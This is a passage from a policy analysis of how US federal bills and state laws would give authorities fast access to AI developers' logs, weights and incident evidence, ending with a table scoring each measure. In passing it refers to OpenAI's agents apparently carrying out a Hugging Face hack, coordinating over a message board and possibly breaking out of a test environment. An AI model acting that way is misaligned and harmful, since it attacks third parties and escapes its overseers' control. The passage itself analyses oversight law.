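Companies can reasonably object that every authority with access to their systems becomes a target for spies. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people, including files from security-clearance checks. This risk is a strong reason to test models on the developer's own machines. It is a weaker reason to withhold an incident's logs, which the authority can keep on a computer with no internet connection.

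Developers may also fear that an expert will take their methods to a rival, or that officials will use an emergency to learn things that help them negotiate contracts. The law could bar examiners from working for a competitor for a fixed period, and bar purchasing departments from seeing the material. The court should keep a complete record of what examiners opened and copied. In the EU, this record could replace the provider's own logs when the Commission has logging switched off.

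Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, so when a developer objects, a judge should ask which file or technique it wants to protect. If the developer can identify one, the judge can restrict who sees that item without delaying access to the rest.

The civil-liberties objection is that an order for every log between two dates could expose the private conversations with a model of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with an incident. FISA requires officials to follow the same privacy procedures in an emergency as under a normal court order, including limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans. For AI logs, investigators could have the developer search for the victim's network addresses and stolen credentials, then read only the sessions that match.

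A freeze also keeps data that customers expected the developer to delete. Three days of extra storage is a modest intrusion if nobody can read the data without a judge's approval. But some business customers have zero data retention, so the developer may have nothing of theirs to freeze. An order to start recording their sessions would be new surveillance, much closer to a wiretap than to a preservation order, and should require a judge's approval first.

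Companies will hesitate to obey an urgent order if doing so exposes them to lawsuits from customers. FISA bars lawsuits against companies for complying with a court order or an emergency request under the Act. An AI law could give developers the same protection for complying with a freeze. Officials who lie to obtain an order should have no such protection, and the government should compensate the company for any resulting loss. Compensation would still be a poor remedy for leaked weights, because it can't make them secret again.

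## Which new laws and proposals would give faster access?

No American legislature has adopted the system described above, in which a duty official freezes the records, a judge approves access and independent experts read the evidence. Since 2025, lawmakers have mostly added reporting duties and audits, which give an authority more information about a developer but no access to its logs. Only one of the main federal bills would let an official demand a model's weights.

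### A federal power to demand the weights

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply, on request, the materials the programme needs. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, and the software that runs it.

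A developer that refused couldn't lawfully release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so the minimum fine might not persuade it to comply. The ban on release would put more pressure on a company with a product ready to sell. The bill would probably also reach prototypes, since it covers a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The EU's AI Act arguably exempts prototypes.

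The Secretary is less certain to be able to obtain the logs of a past incident. The list of materials is open-ended but doesn't name them, and the programme's purpose is to measure how likely a model is to cause an incident. An official could argue that transcripts of a real attack are the best available data on that likelihood. The bill's broad definition of an incident includes a model operating beyond its intended scope, but developers wouldn't have to report incidents, so the department would have to hear of them from someone else.

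The phrase "on request" also sets no deadline. The daily fines presumably begin when the developer is late, but the bill doesn't specify when that is. It also gives the developer no chance to take its objections to a judge before the fines begin, a chance the Supreme Court required for business records in *Patel*. Weights would go to a cabinet member without a court's approval, and the bill has no security rules for storing them.

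Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress proposals for continuous monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing. Such monitoring could improve compute records, but Congress would first have to pass another law. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

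### Illinois audits from 2028

Illinois gives private auditors the right to see evidence. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency.

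The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. A safety framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could reasonably ask for some logs and staff messages. However, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies, so the auditor could finish the audit without holding anything that an authority could use as evidence.

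The state receives much less than the auditor sees. The developer has 30 days to send it a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who ask for access still get the redacted version. Yet the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might get them another way, perhaps by subpoena. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

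Annual audits are also poorly suited to emergencies. If an incident happened in February 2028, shortly after an audit, an auditor might not look at it until early 2029. The Act doesn't let the state order an extra audit in between.

The Act's reporting rules would help sooner. Its deadlines and penalties are the same as New York's, so a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The 72-hour report goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency at the same time, whereas California's attorney general has to wait for Cal OES to pass reports on. The Illinois attorney general can then use any investigative powers that other laws provide, because the Act leaves those intact. But Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have fallen outside this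 law as well.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who is qualified to examine an AI company. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

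Neither law appears to let the state demand a developer's evidence. SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and a developer that refuses to let one in doesn't violate SB 813 and faces no penalty under it. A designated verifier's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and governance, but not its findings about particular companies.

The laws could still save time later in an investigation. A judge who needs an expert at short notice could start with a state list of organisations that have already shown their competence and disclosed conflicts of interest. The agency must also consider poor documentation when deciding whether to suspend a verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to keep good files that investigators might later obtain.

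Paying for verification is a harder problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, cites METR's review at OpenAI, which relied on free computing credits from the company. SB 813 provides no money for computing and lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

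### The Carnegie recommendations

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, covers how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. It argues that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they understand AI's risks, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. It therefore treats SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later laws. It recommends that California strengthen its network of outside evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

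The report highlights triage, or how officials sort incoming information about incidents, as part of state capacity. It argues that early choices about matters like this will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage affects access time because an urgent report can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

Singer and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. But the law does not let Cal OES demand the logs it would need to verify an incident report. Few people seem able to do this work, too. According to the report's credits, one of its writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

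### Federal bills on notice and shutdown

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a federal official notice of incidents that the state laws miss. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face hack. The bill follows California's definition of an incident but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. In its commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment.

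The bill doesn't define loss of control, and a report's due date could depend heavily on the definition. If the agents' use of their message board had counted as loss of control, and the 72 hours had run from OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, 13 days before the attack ended. If the 72 hours had instead started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents, the report would have been due two days after the company's public announcement.

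The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives this official no subpoena or other power to demand documents. The Secretary of Commerce could, however, order a model suspended after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying the order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The government would have to prove its case at a hearing on the order. The developer might volunteer its logs if they showed that its model wasn't involved, but if they showed that it was, the bill would give the government no way to get them.

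The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, in that it probably wouldn't cover the hack that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Under the bill, companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Any shutdown order should also require the company to save the logs and checkpoints first.

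Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to notify the Commerce Department of major incidents, and that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Review by a judge would protect a developer from a false claim of emergency. But an attack that interrupts benefit payments might not meet that threshold on the first night, and then no judge would review the claim.

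Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would displace the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and New York would probably lose its chance to require fuller reports after an incident. But the bill exempts generally applicable laws, which should preserve the consumer protection powers behind Alabama's subpoena. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports.

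*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, nothing in the bill would end the ban on state ones, so developers might not have to report to anyone. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws stricter than the federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, she had not published matching bill text a week later, and Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing and audits that would also allow stricter state laws.

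As of September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts support from both parties for some AI rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

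The election could improve access without any new law, because Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas starting in January. Lau and colleagues are tracking promises by incoming chairs to investigate technology companies, including AI developers.

### Evaluators and auditors by invitation

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. Six METR employees at Anthropic are an early example.

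The pledge gives an authority no right to see what the evaluators see. An authority could try to subpoena METR instead of Anthropic, but METR's employees work on Anthropic's hardware, so METR may hold few records of its own. Those employees could still help by telling a judge which logs exist and whether Anthropic's account matches them. A company that wanted its pledge to help in an emergency could agree in advance to let evaluators brief a named regulator or court without asking permission.

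The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is an even weaker source of evidence. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but AP reported on 4 December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Auditors working under the accord need the company's consent, as do officials who want to see their findings.

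### A dedicated investigation body

An AI investigation board could have both the evaluators' expertise and a legal right to the evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues for one by comparing AI with aviation, where one system collects confidential reports of near misses and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. People who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, so they have less reason to hide it. The FRONTIER Act would create an office to receive AI reports but no investigators. Researchers have published designs for an AI board, and the AI Incident Database has collected about 1,600 cases, but the commentary found no law creating a body to investigate such cases.

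The United States tried something similar for hacking with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 under an executive order. In 2024 the board published a thorough investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies' cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of American telecoms companies. This is a good argument for creating an AI board by statute, since a single department could not then abolish it.

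However, a statute may no longer be able to protect the board's members from dismissal. According to the same commentary, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. If that ruling covers an investigation board, a president who disliked an inquiry could dismiss the people running it before their terms ended. A federal board would then need other safeguards, such as a duty to give its evidence to a court as it collects it. A state could set up its own board under its own constitution, but would have more trouble compelling evidence from a company outside the state.

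### Scores against the five steps

The table compares each measure with the position before it. "Slightly" means that the measure could help but doesn't oblige anyone to act faster.

| Measure | Status | Detection | Notice | Issue of an order | Delivery | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill | No | No | Yes, no court order needed | Perhaps: daily fines but no deadline | Yes, for tests of the model |
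| Illinois SB 315 | Law from 2027; audits from 2028 | Slightly, through audits | Yes, but mostly after death or injury | Slightly: a named contact | No | Slightly: auditors may know the systems |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; SB 813 criteria due by 2028 | No | No | No | No | Slightly: a list of experts |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Slightly, through audits | Yes, even without harm | No | No | Slightly, through outside reviewers |
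| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | No | Slightly: 15 days, excluding tests | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Slightly, through evaluators | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks | No | No | Slightly, through evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Slightly | No | No | No | Yes, if the company lets them help |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Slightly, through audits | No | No | No | No |
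| Investigation board | Idea, no bill | No | No | Yes, with standing powers | Perhaps, with subpoenas | Yes, with trained staff |

None of these measures would reliably speed up detection, because none requires a developer to monitor its agents continuously for break-ins. OpenAI's request to California comes closest to requiring this. None of the measures sets a deadline in hours for delivering the evidence, and the signed laws do not speed up delivery at all.

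Even a prompt report can go to the wrong government. If the FRONTIER Act had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have reported it to the US Commerce Department, and Australia would have depended on the department to pass the report on.
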